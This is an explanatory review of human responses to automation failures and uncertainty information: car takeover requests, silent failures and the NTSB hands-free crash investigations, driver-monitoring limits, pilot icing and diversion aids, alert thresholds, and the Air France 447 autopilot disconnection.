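Different people had the accurate and inaccurate robots, so the order of the drives can't explain the effect of accuracy. Drivers with the accurate robot took over faster on both drives. They also complied with more takeover requests when the robot gave explanations on demand. However, this result depends on very few cases, because drivers ignored only 9 of 240 requests in the experiment. Ignoring a request had no serious consequences, since the car avoided the obstacle by itself.

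If the effect on takeover time is real, a wrong explanation can do harm even when the driver does need to take over. A driver who has just heard the robot give the wrong reason for a problem might hesitate when it asks her to take over. She has good reason to trust its explanations less, but if she also distrusts the takeover request, the delay could be dangerous.

Speech also uses up time. At 150 words per minute, a typical speaking rate, a 15-word explanation lasts 6 seconds. A driver who has 7 seconds in total and waits for the explanation to end has 1 second left to act. Taylor and colleagues started timing takeovers only after the words "please take over", so their takeover times exclude any delay before that point. They cite a study of a collision avoidance system in which adding more spoken information cancelled out the benefit of high reliability, because drivers had too much to take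 in. Jansen and colleagues cite another study, in which explanations raised trust in low-risk situations but people preferred none when the risk was high. In thickening fog, the car could explain the problem while there is still time to listen, and keep the takeover request to a few words.

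## What happens when the car fails without warning?

In a silent failure, the car makes a mistake without detecting it, so it gives no warning and the driver has to notice the problem herself. Uncertainty displays can't help her, and in a 2026 experiment, showing drivers what the car had detected didn't clearly improve takeovers either. US investigators examined two fatal crashes in which driver-monitoring systems had rated the drivers as attentive in the last seconds before impact.

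### Why an uncertainty display can't help

An uncertainty display can only show uncertainty that the system has calculated. The software can measure how much fog degrades its camera data, but if it classifies a stopped van as background, nothing in its data conflicts with an empty road. Its estimated uncertainty stays low, so the display shows no warning and nothing triggers a takeover request.

Suppose a driver is supervising a Level 2 car at 110 km/h on a motorway at night when a broken-down van comes into view 150 metres ahead, about 5 seconds away. The car's radar picks up an echo, but the software discards it because signs and bridges produce similar echoes. The camera software doesn't recognise the van either, so the car doesn't slow down.

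The driver has to see the van and work out that it is standing still, which is hard in the dark because the main cue is that it looks larger as she gets closer. She also has to realise that her car isn't going to brake. Until it would normally start braking, the car behaves just as it would if it had detected the van, so a driver who trusts it may wait to see what it does. Stopping from 110 km/h takes about 58 metres if she brakes hard, at 8 m/s². That leaves 92 metres, or 3 seconds, for everything she has to do before braking.

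A display could even make such failures more dangerous by reassuring her. Suppose she would catch 70% of all failures without a display. With a display that announces half of them, she catches 95% of the announced ones and a share *x* of the others. Her total is

0.5 × 95% + 0.5 × *x*,

which equals 70% when *x* is 45%. If the calm display makes her so much less watchful that she catches fewer than 45% of the unannounced failures, she is worse off with it. But if the display announces 80% of failures, she is better off even if she misses all the others, because 0.8 × 95% = 76%. So a lot depends on what share of its failures the system can detect. The fog experiment with the heartbeat display couldn't measure any loss of watchfulness, because its only failure came when the display was already at its maximum.

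### How drivers respond without a takeover request

*Toward Computational Simulations of Behavior During Automated Driving Takeovers* (McDonald, Alambeigi and Engström, 2019) reviewed experiments on takeovers and driver behaviour. It found that silent failures, the time budget, repeated exposure to takeovers, and handheld tasks significantly influence takeover time and also affect how well drivers control the car afterwards.

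Individual experiments suggest that silent failures are harmful. *From Awareness to Intent* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) cites one in which drivers braked later and took over less well after a silent failure than when driving manually. In another, drivers busy with a different task responded more slowly and strayed out of their lane more when lane keeping failed silently. This fits the pooled takeover times, which were about half a second longer for drivers who received no takeover request.

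An announcement can also mislead the driver. *Under pressure* (Payre, Perelló-March and Birrell, 2023) compared a silent failure with a very conspicuous one in a simulated Level 3 car. Of the 38 drivers recruited, one dropped out with simulator sickness. The drivers did a word search on paper while the car drove. During one drive, the turn signals failed to appear on the car's screens as it overtook. During another, a ransom message with the driver's name on it appeared on the touchscreen and demanded £200 in Bitcoin. The automation kept driving properly both times and made no takeover requests.

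According to the paper's abstract, drivers took over more often after the ransom message than after the silent failure, but the difference (nine drivers compared with six) wasn't statistically significant. There is better evidence that the message made drivers wary, since 24 went back to their word search after it, compared with 32 after the silent failure.

Only one of the six people who took over after the silent failure reported noticing that the signals were missing. Nobody took over in a drive with no failure, so the other five may have been reacting to something about the failure that they couldn't name. They may instead have been reacting to the overtaking itself, but it's hard to tell with so few people.

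The car was driving properly, so the drivers who left it alone made the better choice. One driver who took over after the ransom message crashed about 4 seconds later. The message was impossible to miss but didn't indicate whether the steering and brakes still worked, which drivers needed to know. The experiment can't show how people respond when a car fails to detect an obstacle and gives no warning, because neither failure put drivers in danger until they took over.

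### Showing drivers what the car has detected

If the system can't calculate its own doubt, a display could instead show its picture of the road and let the driver look for mistakes. A pedestrian with no marking, for example, is one that the car may have missed. Wang and colleagues tested this idea with 48 drivers, aged 23 to 42, in a simulated Level 2 car. They divided the drivers into four groups of 12, with different graphics over the view of the road:

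- Boxes and labels marked the objects that the car had detected.
- A green line showed the path that the car planned to take over the next 3 to 5 seconds.
- Both the boxes and the line appeared together.
- A comparison group had no graphics.

Half of each group drove by day and half by night. Each driver experienced six silent failures. In three, the hazard was in plain view, such as roadworks. In the other three, it was hidden at first, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked car. When the car failed, the box was missing from the hazard, the green line ran into the hazard, or both. After each event, drivers rated their situation awareness, their trust and how safe they felt. The researchers also recorded brain activity, muscle activity, whether drivers took over, and how early.

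Drivers took over in about 85% of the failures in the analysis. None of the graphics had a significant overall effect on whether drivers took over. The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their situation awareness by 0.61 points on a scale up to 7, and drivers with higher ratings took over more often and earlier.

From this, Wang and colleagues conclude that the graphics helped indirectly, by improving awareness. Their statistical model splits each display's effect into a part that works through awareness and a part that doesn't. The part that works through awareness was significant for whether drivers took over with all three displays, but for how early they took over only with the boxes. The whole effect, however, is the sum of the two parts. For the green line, the estimates are +0.33 through awareness and −0.34 by other routes, which nearly cancel. The total for the boxes is +0.44, which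 makes them the most promising of the three, but the experiment was too small to establish that they help.

The awareness ratings are also weak evidence, because drivers gave them after each event, when they already knew whether they had avoided the hazard. A driver who has just braked for a pedestrian will probably say she was aware of the situation, so successful takeovers could have raised the ratings, rather than awareness improving the takeovers. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can influence such ratings.

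The effect on trust is more worrying. On a trust measure that averaged 46, drivers scored about 16 points higher with the green line than without graphics, and about 21 points higher with the line and boxes together, even though every driver's car had missed the same six hazards. A display that raises trust in a car this unreliable, without clearly improving takeovers, could easily do more harm than good. Drivers with both kinds of graphics also reported lower awareness than those with boxes alone, perhaps because there was too much to look at.

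An earlier study, cited by Wang and colleagues, had more encouraging results for showing the planned path. Projecting it onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures, though Wang and colleagues describe the study's hazards as relatively simple. The type of failure may explain the different results. When a car is about to leave its lane in a bend, the driver can see that the projected path is wrong as soon as it appears. But if the car has missed a pedestrian, the path looks the same as it would on an empty road, so the driver has to see the pedestrian before she can tell that anything is wrong.

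Darkness and hidden hazards affected takeovers more than the graphics did. Drivers took over about 0.6 seconds later at night and about 1.1 seconds later when the hazard was hidden, and they missed more failures in both conditions. The paper is inconsistent about why night was worse. Its results show lower situation awareness at night, but its discussion describes a "night-time vigilance effect" with higher awareness.

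Real drivers would probably do worse than these participants, who had no other task. The participants also had good reason to expect the car to fail, because they had practised with a silent failure beforehand and then met six more in a single drive.

### Two fatal crashes in hands-free mode

The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) investigates two night-time crashes in early 2024 in which the drivers weren't expecting a failure. In each, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system, hit a stationary car at motorway speed. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered beforehand.

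The later crash happened in Philadelphia at 3:16 a.m. on 3 March. A Toyota Prius had broken down in the left lane of a motorway work zone, and the driver of a Hyundai Elantra had stopped behind it to help. The Ford hit the Elantra at 117 km/h, where the limit was 72 km/h, and the drivers of both stationary cars died.

Two seconds before the impact, the Ford's combined radar and camera data showed a moving vehicle, probably a car that had just swerved around the stopped ones. The system then recorded no vehicle ahead for about a second. It registered the Elantra only 0.4 seconds before the impact, from 15 metres away, with a confidence of 0 on a scale from 0 to 5. Automatic emergency braking required a 5. Even a display that showed this reading immediately would have given the driver less than half a second's warning.

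The NTSB estimated the driver's blood alcohol at about twice the level at which Pennsylvania presumes impairment. The monitoring system recorded her looking at the windscreen throughout the last 5 seconds and rated her as attentive with high confidence. But a still image from the same camera shows her holding what looks like a phone at the top of the steering wheel. Investigators put another person in the same position in the same model of car and had him look at a phone held there. The system classified his gaze as on the windscreen every time.

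The San Antonio crash happened eight days earlier, at 9:48 p.m. A Honda had stopped in the centre lane of a motorway, for reasons the NTSB couldn't determine, and the Ford hit it at 120 km/h. The Honda's driver died. The module that should have stored the radar and camera data recorded nothing about the crash, so nobody knows whether the sensors detected the Honda. Data from other modules show that emergency braking was switched on but the car never triggered it.

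This driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station. In the last 5 seconds before the crash, he looked at the road three times, for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. The monitoring system rated him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. He had received two alerts to watch the road, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. The road was straight and lit, and the Honda would have been in view for about 12 seconds.

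Neither driver got a warning from the car, but the failures were not surprising to Ford. It designed its cruise control not to slow down for stationary vehicles at speeds above 105 km/h, although hands-free mode works up to 129 km/h. At long range the sensors can mistake a sign or a bridge for a stopped car, and sudden braking for no reason endangers the traffic behind. Emergency braking could still operate at these speeds, but Ford told the NTSB that it wouldn't expect current radar and camera systems to identify a stationary car at night at high speed with enough confidence to brake. The cruise control's limit was fixed and known in advance, so drivers could have learned about it without an uncertainty estimate, but the owner's manual didn't mention it.

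In both cases, the NTSB listed the driver's failure to respond as the first cause and attributed it partly to overreliance on the automation. In San Antonio, it listed the system's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing cause. In Philadelphia, it listed the Ford's speed and a design that let drivers set the automation well above the speed limit. It also found that an attentive driver would have had time to at least begin an evasive manoeuvre. Other drivers had just avoided the same stopped cars, though the driver in Philadelphia then lost control and hit the barriers.

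The two crashes show how a silent failure can kill people, but not how often this happens or whether hands-free driving is more dangerous than manual driving. Drunk and distracted people also crash cars with no automation. Better statistics are hard to get because US rules don't require cars to record whether partial automation was on, and manufacturers may not hear about a crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an online forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the NTSB.

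### What driver-monitoring cameras can establish

A driver-monitoring camera tracks the driver's head and eyes, and software uses this to estimate which part of the cabin or road she is looking at. This is useful because a driver looking at the central screen can't see a stopped car ahead. But whether the system detects distraction depends on the rule it applies.

These Fords were set to alert drivers who looked away from the road for 5 continuous seconds, but a 0.2-second glance back normally reset the timer. A driver could therefore look away for 4.8 seconds, glance at the road for 0.2 seconds and repeat this indefinitely without an alert, watching the road only 4% of the time. At 120 km/h, she would travel 160 metres between glances. The San Antonio driver's pattern was less extreme, but it reset the timer in the same way.

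Detecting repeated short glances away from the road could fix this particular problem. Euro NCAP, the European car safety rating programme, already requires this for its top ratings. The NTSB recommended that Ford add it to new cars, and that its systems also distinguish looking at the road from looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. The latter may be harder, because the camera on the steering column faces the driver and can't see what is between the wheel and the windscreen. The system in these cars also wasn't designed to detect drunkenness or drowsiness.

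Even a perfect measurement of gaze wouldn't show whether a driver has understood what is in front of her. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people briefly viewed driving scenes and had to spot sudden, obvious hazards. When only 1% of the scenes contained a hazard, they missed 57% of the hazards. People did much better in a related experiment in which half the scenes contained one. A driver whose car has worked well for months faces conditions more like those in the first experiment, so she could look straight at a stopped car and not register it in time.

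Drivers also need time to understand the road again after they look up. In a simulator study of manual driving that the NTSB describes, the hazard began once drivers had looked back at the road from something inside the car, so a camera would have classified them all as watching the road. They took an average of 2 seconds to respond after glances longer than 1.6 seconds. After glances shorter than 1.1 seconds, they took 1.5 seconds and had no collisions.

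Brain activity might one day provide a more direct measure. In the experiment with boxes and planned paths, drivers who reported higher situation awareness had weaker alpha waves, a rhythm that tends to weaken when people pay attention to what they see. But the statistical model explained only about 5% of the variation in that signal, far too little to judge whether a particular driver has noticed a stopped van. Drivers also had to wear 32 electrodes on their heads.

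## Does confidence information help pilots use decision aids?

In a 2006 simulator experiment with an icing aid, pilots who could see the aid's confidence at each moment stalled less often than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. Experiments with other kinds of aid have had mixed results. Pilots with a decision aid are better placed than a driver whose car fails without warning, because they already have the controls. They can also check the aid's advice against what the aircraft does, though in ice they may have only seconds to do so.

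### Why wrong advice about ice is dangerous

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and the airflow separates from its upper surface. Ice makes a wing stall at a smaller angle and a higher speed. The pilot recovers by pushing the controls forward, which lowers the nose and reduces the angle.

The tailplane, the small wing at the back, normally pushes down and so keeps the nose up. If ice makes it stall, the downward push disappears and the nose drops. This tends to happen on approach, because extending the flaps changes the airflow over the tail. To recover, the pilot has to pull back hard, which would make a wing stall worse. Pushing forward, the recovery for a wing stall, steepens the dive when the tailplane has stalled. A pilot who chooses the wrong recovery near the ground may not have time to try the other.

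Very few aircraft are prone to tailplane stalls, according to Flying's *Ice-Contaminated Tailplane Can Bring About Deadly Consequences*. So in most aircraft, pushing forward is the right default when ice causes a stall, and an aid that distinguishes wing ice from tail ice is useful mainly in the few that are prone to tailplane stalls.

Pilots often can't tell by looking where ice has formed on their aircraft. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports survey responses from 386 regional airline pilots. Of these, 93% relied mainly on visual checks to detect ice, although pilots can't always see the tail, especially at night. Bragg and colleagues were developing an aid that measures how the aircraft is flying and responding to the controls, then uses a neural network (software that learns patterns from examples) to estimate the ice's effect on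 both. The estimate can be uncertain, partly because some long waves of rising and sinking air reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice.

Sarter and Schroeder had already tested how pilots cope when such an aid is wrong, in *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*. Twenty-seven commercial pilots each flew 20 approaches in a moving simulator, eight with ice on the wing, eight with ice on the tailplane and four with no ice. Nine pilots had no aid, nine had a status display that showed where the ice was, and nine had a command display that told them how to respond. The information on the displays was right 70% of the time.

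According to Bragg and colleagues, pilots stalled 30% of the time without the aid, 18% of the time with accurate information and 89% of the time with inaccurate information. If these rates apply across the board, an aid that is right 70% of the time leads to a stall rate of

0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 89% ≈ 39%,

which is worse than having no aid. It would have to be right about 83% of the time to break even. Now suppose pilots could recognise all the wrong advice and ignore it, and that they then stalled as often as pilots without the aid. Their stall rate would be

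0.7 × 18% + 0.3 × 30% ≈ 22%.

The aid is equally accurate in both calculations, but the stall rate falls by nearly half. This reduction is roughly the most that pilots could gain from knowing when to distrust the aid.

Wrong information did the most harm when it came from the command display. A pilot with a status display still has to choose the recovery, which may give her a moment to notice that the diagnosis doesn't fit. Bragg and colleagues therefore suggest command displays for problems that need an immediate response, and status displays when there is more time or a wrong action would have severe consequences. This advice is hard to apply to icing near the ground, which can be both urgent and very dangerous to get wrong.

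### Thirty instructor pilots

McGuirl and Sarter (2006), in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids*, tested whether pilots would use a neural-network icing aid better if they could see its confidence change. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a motion-base simulator. Half knew only the aid's overall reliability, while the other half saw a continually updated display of its confidence.

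Pilots with the updated information had significantly fewer icing-related stalls. They were also more likely to reverse their first response to the ice when it didn't work. That could explain some of the difference in stalls, because a pilot who has just pushed forward on the aid's advice can sometimes still recover by pulling back. If the aid had shown low confidence in its diagnosis, she would already have had the other diagnosis in mind.

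The updated group also estimated the aid's accuracy more precisely. This is slightly surprising because the experimenters had told the other group how reliable the aid was overall. Perhaps those pilots gave too much weight to a few memorable mistakes. But pilots can estimate overall accuracy well without knowing which advice to follow. The stalls and reversals are better evidence that the updated group used the advice more selectively.

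No group in the experiment got a plain reminder to double-check the aid at the same moments, so some of the benefit could have come from the prompt rather than the confidence information, as with the uncertainty displays in cars. The pilots were instructors and had good reason to expect ice. A crew that meets severe icing once in several years might not look at the display or remember what it means.

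The benefit also depends on whether the aid's confidence falls when it is wrong. Suppose the display flags only half of the wrong advice from the earlier aid, and pilots ignore the flagged advice and follow everything else. Their stall rate would be

0.70 × 18% + 0.15 × 30% + 0.15 × 89% ≈ 30%,

the same as with no aid at all. So a display that misses half of the aid's errors could be just good enough to cancel out the harm the aid does.

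Experiments with people who supervise uncrewed vehicles have been less encouraging. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (2024), participants who saw the automation's confidence used its advice no more accurately than those who didn't. They also decided no faster, and their ratings of workload, trust and usability were no better. The researchers suggest that confidence information may help more when people have another task, because they have less time to check the advice themselves. This would fit the icing experiment, where pilots had to diagnose the icing while flying the approach.

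People may also see confidence information and not act on it. In *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* (2020), participants looked for potholes with a drone that could also do the inspection automatically. When the simulated weather turned bad, a reliability indicator showed that the automatic inspection had become much worse. Participants who had only the indicator kept relying on the automation, although they would have done better by hand. Those who also got a verbal cue distinguished potholes from undamaged road significantly better in the bad weather, but overall accuracy didn't differ significantly between the groups. Pilots trying to avoid a stall in a simulator probably have a stronger reason to act on a low reading than people looking for potholes.

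### When two sources disagree

Even without a confidence display, pilots can sometimes tell that an instrument may be wrong because another instrument shows something different. Weather radar is a common example. An airliner's own radar scans the sky ahead, while a datalink brings pictures from NEXRAD, a US network of ground-based weather radars. The NEXRAD picture covers a wider area but arrives late. Parmar (2020), in *Effects of Probabilistic Flight-Route Risk Estimates for Enhanced Decisions (FRREED)*, describes a delay of 5 to 7 minutes before the data reach the cockpit and another 5 to 7 minutes before the next update, so the picture can be up to 14 minutes old. In that time, a storm moving at 30 knots covers 7 nautical miles, about a third of the 20 miles that US guidance tells pilots to keep from hazardous weather. The two displays can therefore disagree even when both are working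 properly.

*Reactions of Air Transport Flight Crews to Displays of Weather* (Bliss, Fallon and colleagues, 2005) describes a NASA-funded simulator study in which 15 crews, each with a pilot and a copilot, had both an onboard radar display and a NEXRAD display. The researchers varied whether the displays agreed, how far away the weather was, and which pilot was flying. Crews often chose to fly around the weather. When the displays disagreed, they trusted the onboard radar more but used NEXRAD to improve their awareness of the wider situation. They reported less situation awareness and a higher workload when the weather was further away.

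Relying on each source for what it does best is sensible, and a good example of what Lee and See call specificity. These crews did it without a confidence percentage on either display. They needed to know where each picture came from and how old it was. Parmar reports that pilots typically don't allow enough for the delay in NEXRAD and treat it as live, so showing the age of the data more clearly might help them more than a general confidence level.

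*An Examination of Pilot-Reported Trust and Response to Information Conflicts* surveyed 108 airline, corporate and private pilots and found that weather was the most common subject of conflicting information. The conflict was typically between a certified instrument in the panel and an uncertified app on an electronic flight bag, the tablet that many pilots carry. Most pilots trusted the certified source because they considered it more accurate, reliable and up to date, and knew more about where its information came from.

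Most pilots also acted on the certified source, partly because they trusted it. Their training and the rules also required them to use it, and in some conflicts it indicated the more hazardous situation. Acting on the more hazardous indication can make sense even for a pilot who thinks the other source is more likely to be right. If a detour burns ten minutes of fuel and a thunderstorm could destroy the aircraft, even a small chance of a storm justifies the detour. The survey relies on pilots' memories of past conflicts, though, and people probably remember the ones they handled well.

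A display can show pilots the risk from weather as a probability, so they don't have to work it out from a radar picture. Parmar tested an aid that gave the probability that a route would come within 20 nautical miles of hazardous weather in the next 45 minutes. One group had only NEXRAD weather radar, while the other groups also had the probability, at one of three levels of accuracy. The lowest level matched current forecasting, the middle one was about the best that forecasters might achieve soon, and the highest would need a major advance in technology.

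*Effects of Probabilistic Risk Situation Awareness Tool (RSAT)* reports the results of this kind of aid as Brier skill scores. A Brier score is the average of (*p* − *o*)², where *p* is the probability someone gives for an event and *o* is 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. Someone who gives an 80% chance of a storm that then arrives scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. The skill score is

1 − (Brier score with the aid / Brier score without it),

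so it is 0 if the aid makes no difference and 1 if it makes people's judgements perfect.

The skill score was 0.41 with the most accurate aid but only 0.07 with the aid that was as accurate as current forecasts. So people used the probabilities, but today's forecasts would have improved their judgements by only about 7%. People's judgements were also much less well calibrated than the aid they used. The paper recommends similar research with pilots before anyone introduces such tools in cockpits.

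### How cautious should an alert be?

Many cockpit aids sound an alert when the estimated risk passes a threshold, rather than showing a probability. Lowering the threshold reduces missed hazards but produces more false alarms. Designers can add an intermediate alert level, which makes the alert a very simple uncertainty display.

Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, tested both choices with a display of nearby air traffic. In each of two experiments, 12 student pilots used a joystick to keep a cursor inside a target, as a stand-in for flying, while watching for aircraft that would come within 3 miles of their own. A new aircraft appeared every 10 seconds, and about half were conflicts. The alert was right about 75% of the time. In the first experiment, it produced about as many misses as false alarms. In the second, it had a lower threshold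 and produced about four false alarms for every miss.

Pilots did better with the lower threshold. Their tracking error was 11% smaller, apparently because they could rely on the alert to catch most conflicts and so spent less time checking the traffic. They were also much better at telling conflicts from other traffic. Their sensitivity (*d′*) rose from 1.89 to 3.38, equivalent to a rise from about 83% to 95% correct for someone equally inclined to answer yes or no. In some conditions pilots responded about a second later, which may have helped, since a conflict is easier to judge once the two aircraft are closer.

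The improvement seems too large to be explained by the alert's accuracy, which was only slightly higher in the second experiment. Wickens and Colcombe acknowledge that they can't fully explain it. Each experiment tested a different group of only 12 pilots, so some of the difference could be because the second group was better at the task.

The benefit of a low threshold also depends on how common conflicts are. In the second experiment, the alert sounded for about 91% of conflicts and 47% of other aircraft. With so many conflicts, about 72% of the alerts were true. If only one aircraft in 100 were a conflict, the share of true alerts would be

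0.01 × 91% / (0.01 × 91% + 0.99 × 47%) ≈ 2%.

A pilot who got 50 alerts for each real conflict would soon stop taking the alerts seriously. Wickens and Colcombe warn against extending their result to systems with so many false alerts.

Adding a "maybe" level did not help in either experiment. When the risk was intermediate, the border of the display turned amber instead of red, or a voice said "traffic" instead of "conflict". In the first experiment, tracking error was 7% larger with the three-level alert, and visual alerts accounted for most of the difference. Pilots responded to conflicts more slowly with the three-level alert when the tracking task was hard, and faster with it when the task was easy. In the second experiment, the extra level made pilots less accurate when tracking was hard.

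This seems to be only weak evidence against showing confidence, because the extra level carried very little information. The experimenters' event counts show how often each signal meant a real conflict.

| Share of cases that were conflicts | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two levels: alert | 78% | 72% |
| Two levels: no alert | 29% | 18% |
| Three levels: full alert | 81% | 71% |
| Three levels: "maybe" | 48% | 50% |
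| Three levels: no alert | 28% | 14% |

A good three-level alert would put doubtful cases in the middle level, so that a full alert was nearly always right and no alert nearly always meant no conflict. Here, a full alert was about as reliable with three levels as with two. Pilots had an extra signal to interpret, but the chance of a conflict when they got it was close to 50%, so they still had to look at the traffic and decide for themselves. This result is a good reason not to add levels for their own sake, but it is weak evidence against a system that can separate its good advice from its bad.

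This result counts against the suggestion that confidence information helps whenever people have a second task. The student pilots had a demanding second task, and the extra level hurt their performance most when that task was hard.

### Showing pilots the reasons

Pilots can judge a recommendation better if they know what it is based on. Lyons, Koltai and colleagues tested this in *Engineering Trust in Complex Automated Systems* (2016), using NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, which recommends where to land. Commercial pilots looked at simulated recommendations with different amounts of explanation, including estimates of the chance of success and the reasons for the advice. They trusted the planner more when its recommendations came with more explanation.

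However, higher trust is an improvement only if the planner is reliable. The set-up was also simple, with little of the pressure of a real emergency. The 2024 experiment with uncrewed vehicles is more informative because it measured whether people used the automation correctly. Showing people the automation's reasoning improved correct use, but showing its confidence level did not. Reasons are more useful when the aid has overlooked something, because a pilot may notice that a factor is missing from them but can't tell this from a percentage.

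Pilots may also override a system that they understand and trust. *Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (2025) describes tests of an aircraft that can operate with or without a pilot on board. While taxiing, it accelerated and braked more gently than human pilots do. The engineers considered this correct, but a test pilot could get impatient and take over even though his trust had hardly changed. The researchers inferred trust afterwards from tests they hadn't designed to measure it, but their interpretation seems realistic, and a confidence display would not have prevented the takeover.

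### Recommendations or help from the start?

Confidence levels and explanations are both ways of supporting a recommendation. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024) question whether an aid's job should be to recommend something. They argue that a recommendation encourages pilots to reason backwards from the proposed answer, looking for a reason to reject it. Pilots normally reason forwards, gathering facts and comparing options before they decide. Even on an uneventful flight, they keep in mind where they would land if something went wrong. An aid could help with that preparation before any emergency.

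The researchers tested the idea on diversions, where a crew has to land somewhere other than its destination. They assigned 32 professional pilots to four groups of eight. Every pilot used a computer-based A320 simulator and a separate tablet. The tablet showed a table of nearby airports with the runways, weather, flying time and remaining fuel for each.

- The baseline group had only this table, once an emergency began.
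- In the recommendation group, the tablet suggested up to three airports after the emergency began.
- The continuous-support group could use the table throughout the flight. Yellow and red highlights marked possible problems, such as a wet runway, and adjusted to the type of emergency. The tablet never recommended an airport.
- The combined group had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in the emergency.

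Each pilot faced an engine failure after leaving Geneva, a passenger's heart attack between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the sudden closure of Hamburg airport. In the Hamburg scenario, the aid ranked Hanover first. Hanover looked like a good choice, but the aid didn't account for the many other flights that would also divert there. The researchers counted pilots as overreliant if they chose Hanover without considering the traffic.

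| Support | Overreliant pilots (Hamburg) | Decision time compared with baseline (engine failure) |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 s faster* |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 s faster |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 s faster |

*Not significant at the usual 5% level.

Recommendations led to significantly more overreliance than the plain table did. Both groups with continuous support did better than the group with recommendations alone, as Zhang and colleagues expected, but the experiment was too small to confirm either difference. The kind of test the researchers used gives p-values of about 0.30 and 0.16 for these two comparisons. The group with no AI had the least overreliance, although its pilots took longer to decide after the engine failure.

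The highlights could also mislead pilots. Some airports near Hamburg, including Berlin, had slightly wet runways, which the aid marked in red. Pilots in the baseline group saw the same runway data and thought the wetness unimportant. Pilots with the highlights mostly agreed, but many found the red hard to ignore, and one said it had made him look at Hanover. A red highlight is in effect an alert with a low threshold, and here it steered pilots away from a good airport.

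Confidence information probably wouldn't have helped with Hanover, because the aid's data on the airport were accurate and the problem was traffic, which the aid didn't factor in. The researchers had told pilots that the aid left out anything not shown in the table. Three pilots in the recommendation group set the recommendations aside and thought through the options themselves, and two of them thought of the traffic.

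The heart attack scenario gives the strongest support for preparing early. Many pilots in the combined group had already chosen Casablanca as the place to go if something urgent happened. When the aid then recommended it, they could quickly confirm their plan, and they decided 82 seconds faster on average than pilots who had only recommendations. This difference wasn't significant at the 5% level either (p = 0.073). The researchers timed decisions from when pilots entered emergency mode, so they didn't count the time spent preparing. Leaving out that time is reasonable if the pilots would otherwise have been idle, but these pilots knew that an emergency was coming within minutes. On a real six-hour flight, they might not keep studying the table.

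The preparation was less useful in the other scenarios. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved far enough that they had to look at the options again. Before Hamburg closed, most had planned for an emergency that needed a quick landing, but the closure meant they needed a convenient airport near Hamburg.

In interviews afterwards, 30 of the 32 pilots said the main benefit was having so much information in one place, which even the baseline group had. Seventeen pilots found recommendations helpful or asked for them, while 11 rejected them or found them unhelpful. Only three wondered why the aid had made a particular recommendation, but 17 wanted to know exactly what its figures included, such as whether the flying time allowed for the approach or whether the fuel figure included the final reserve.

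Some pilots suggested that the aid should hold back its recommendation until they had made up their own minds. One captain said he already asks for his first officer's opinion before giving his own, so that the first officer doesn't just agree with him. Earlier research that Zhang and colleagues cite found that delaying advice this way reduces overreliance, but people don't like it, and they get no help while they are deciding.

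## What happens when flight automation hands control back to pilots?

Pilots are usually better prepared than drivers to take back control, but they may have to fly with the same faulty instruments that made the autopilot disconnect. In the best-known case, Air France flight 447, the crew lost control of an otherwise sound aircraft in about a minute.

A two-pilot crew in cruise usually has more time to respond than a driver. But an autopilot that loses the data it needs can disconnect immediately, so the pilots already have control when they hear the alert, whereas a Level 3 car normally keeps driving for a while after requesting a takeover. Other alerts may sound at the same time because the autopilot, engine controls and pilots' displays depend on some of the same sensors.

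### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the *Final Report* (2012) by BEA, the French air accident investigation agency, the sequence began when ice crystals blocked the pitot probes. These are forward-facing tubes that measure air pressure, which the aircraft's computers use to calculate airspeed.

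The captain had left for his rest period about ten minutes earlier. According to the BEA, the copilot flying had 2,936 hours of experience and the copilot monitoring had 6,547. They were cruising at 35,000 feet, at night, in light turbulence.

When the measured speeds no longer matched, the autopilot disconnected, followed by the autothrust, which controls engine power. The flight computers also switched to a backup mode without the usual protection against stalling. The flying pilot said "I have the controls" almost at once. The aircraft was rolling right, and he pulled the stick back and to the left. By the measure researchers use for drivers, this was a very fast takeover. But the nose rose to 11 degrees within ten seconds, and the aircraft began a steep climb that it couldn't sustain.

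The aircraft would have stayed nearly level, at least for a while, if the pilot had done nothing but keep the wings steady. But it needed more power, because the engine fans were turning at 84% of their reference speed and level flight required 95%.

Eleven seconds after the disconnection, the monitoring pilot said they had lost the speeds. He then noticed the climb and told his colleague several times to descend. The flying pilot lowered the nose, but not enough to stop the climb. The left-hand speed display was wrong for 29 seconds and was correct again after 31 seconds. By then the aircraft was about 2,000 feet higher and 50 knots slower.

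The stall warning started 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The flying pilot should have lowered the nose, but he applied full power and pulled back. The aircraft reached about 38,000 feet and then fell with its nose still up. When the captain returned, a little over a minute and a half after the disconnection, the aircraft was descending at about 10,000 feet per minute. None of the three pilots had mentioned the stall warning by the time the recordings ended, 4 minutes and 23 seconds after the disconnection.

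### What the crew could and couldn't know

The crew knew early on that their speed readings were wrong, but not why so much else had changed at the same moment. The computers had detected the inconsistent speeds and rejected them, but the central screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of the autothrust. BEA found that none of the messages in those first 46 seconds helped the crew identify the problem. The crew never connected it with the emergency procedure for unreliable airspeed, which they had practised.

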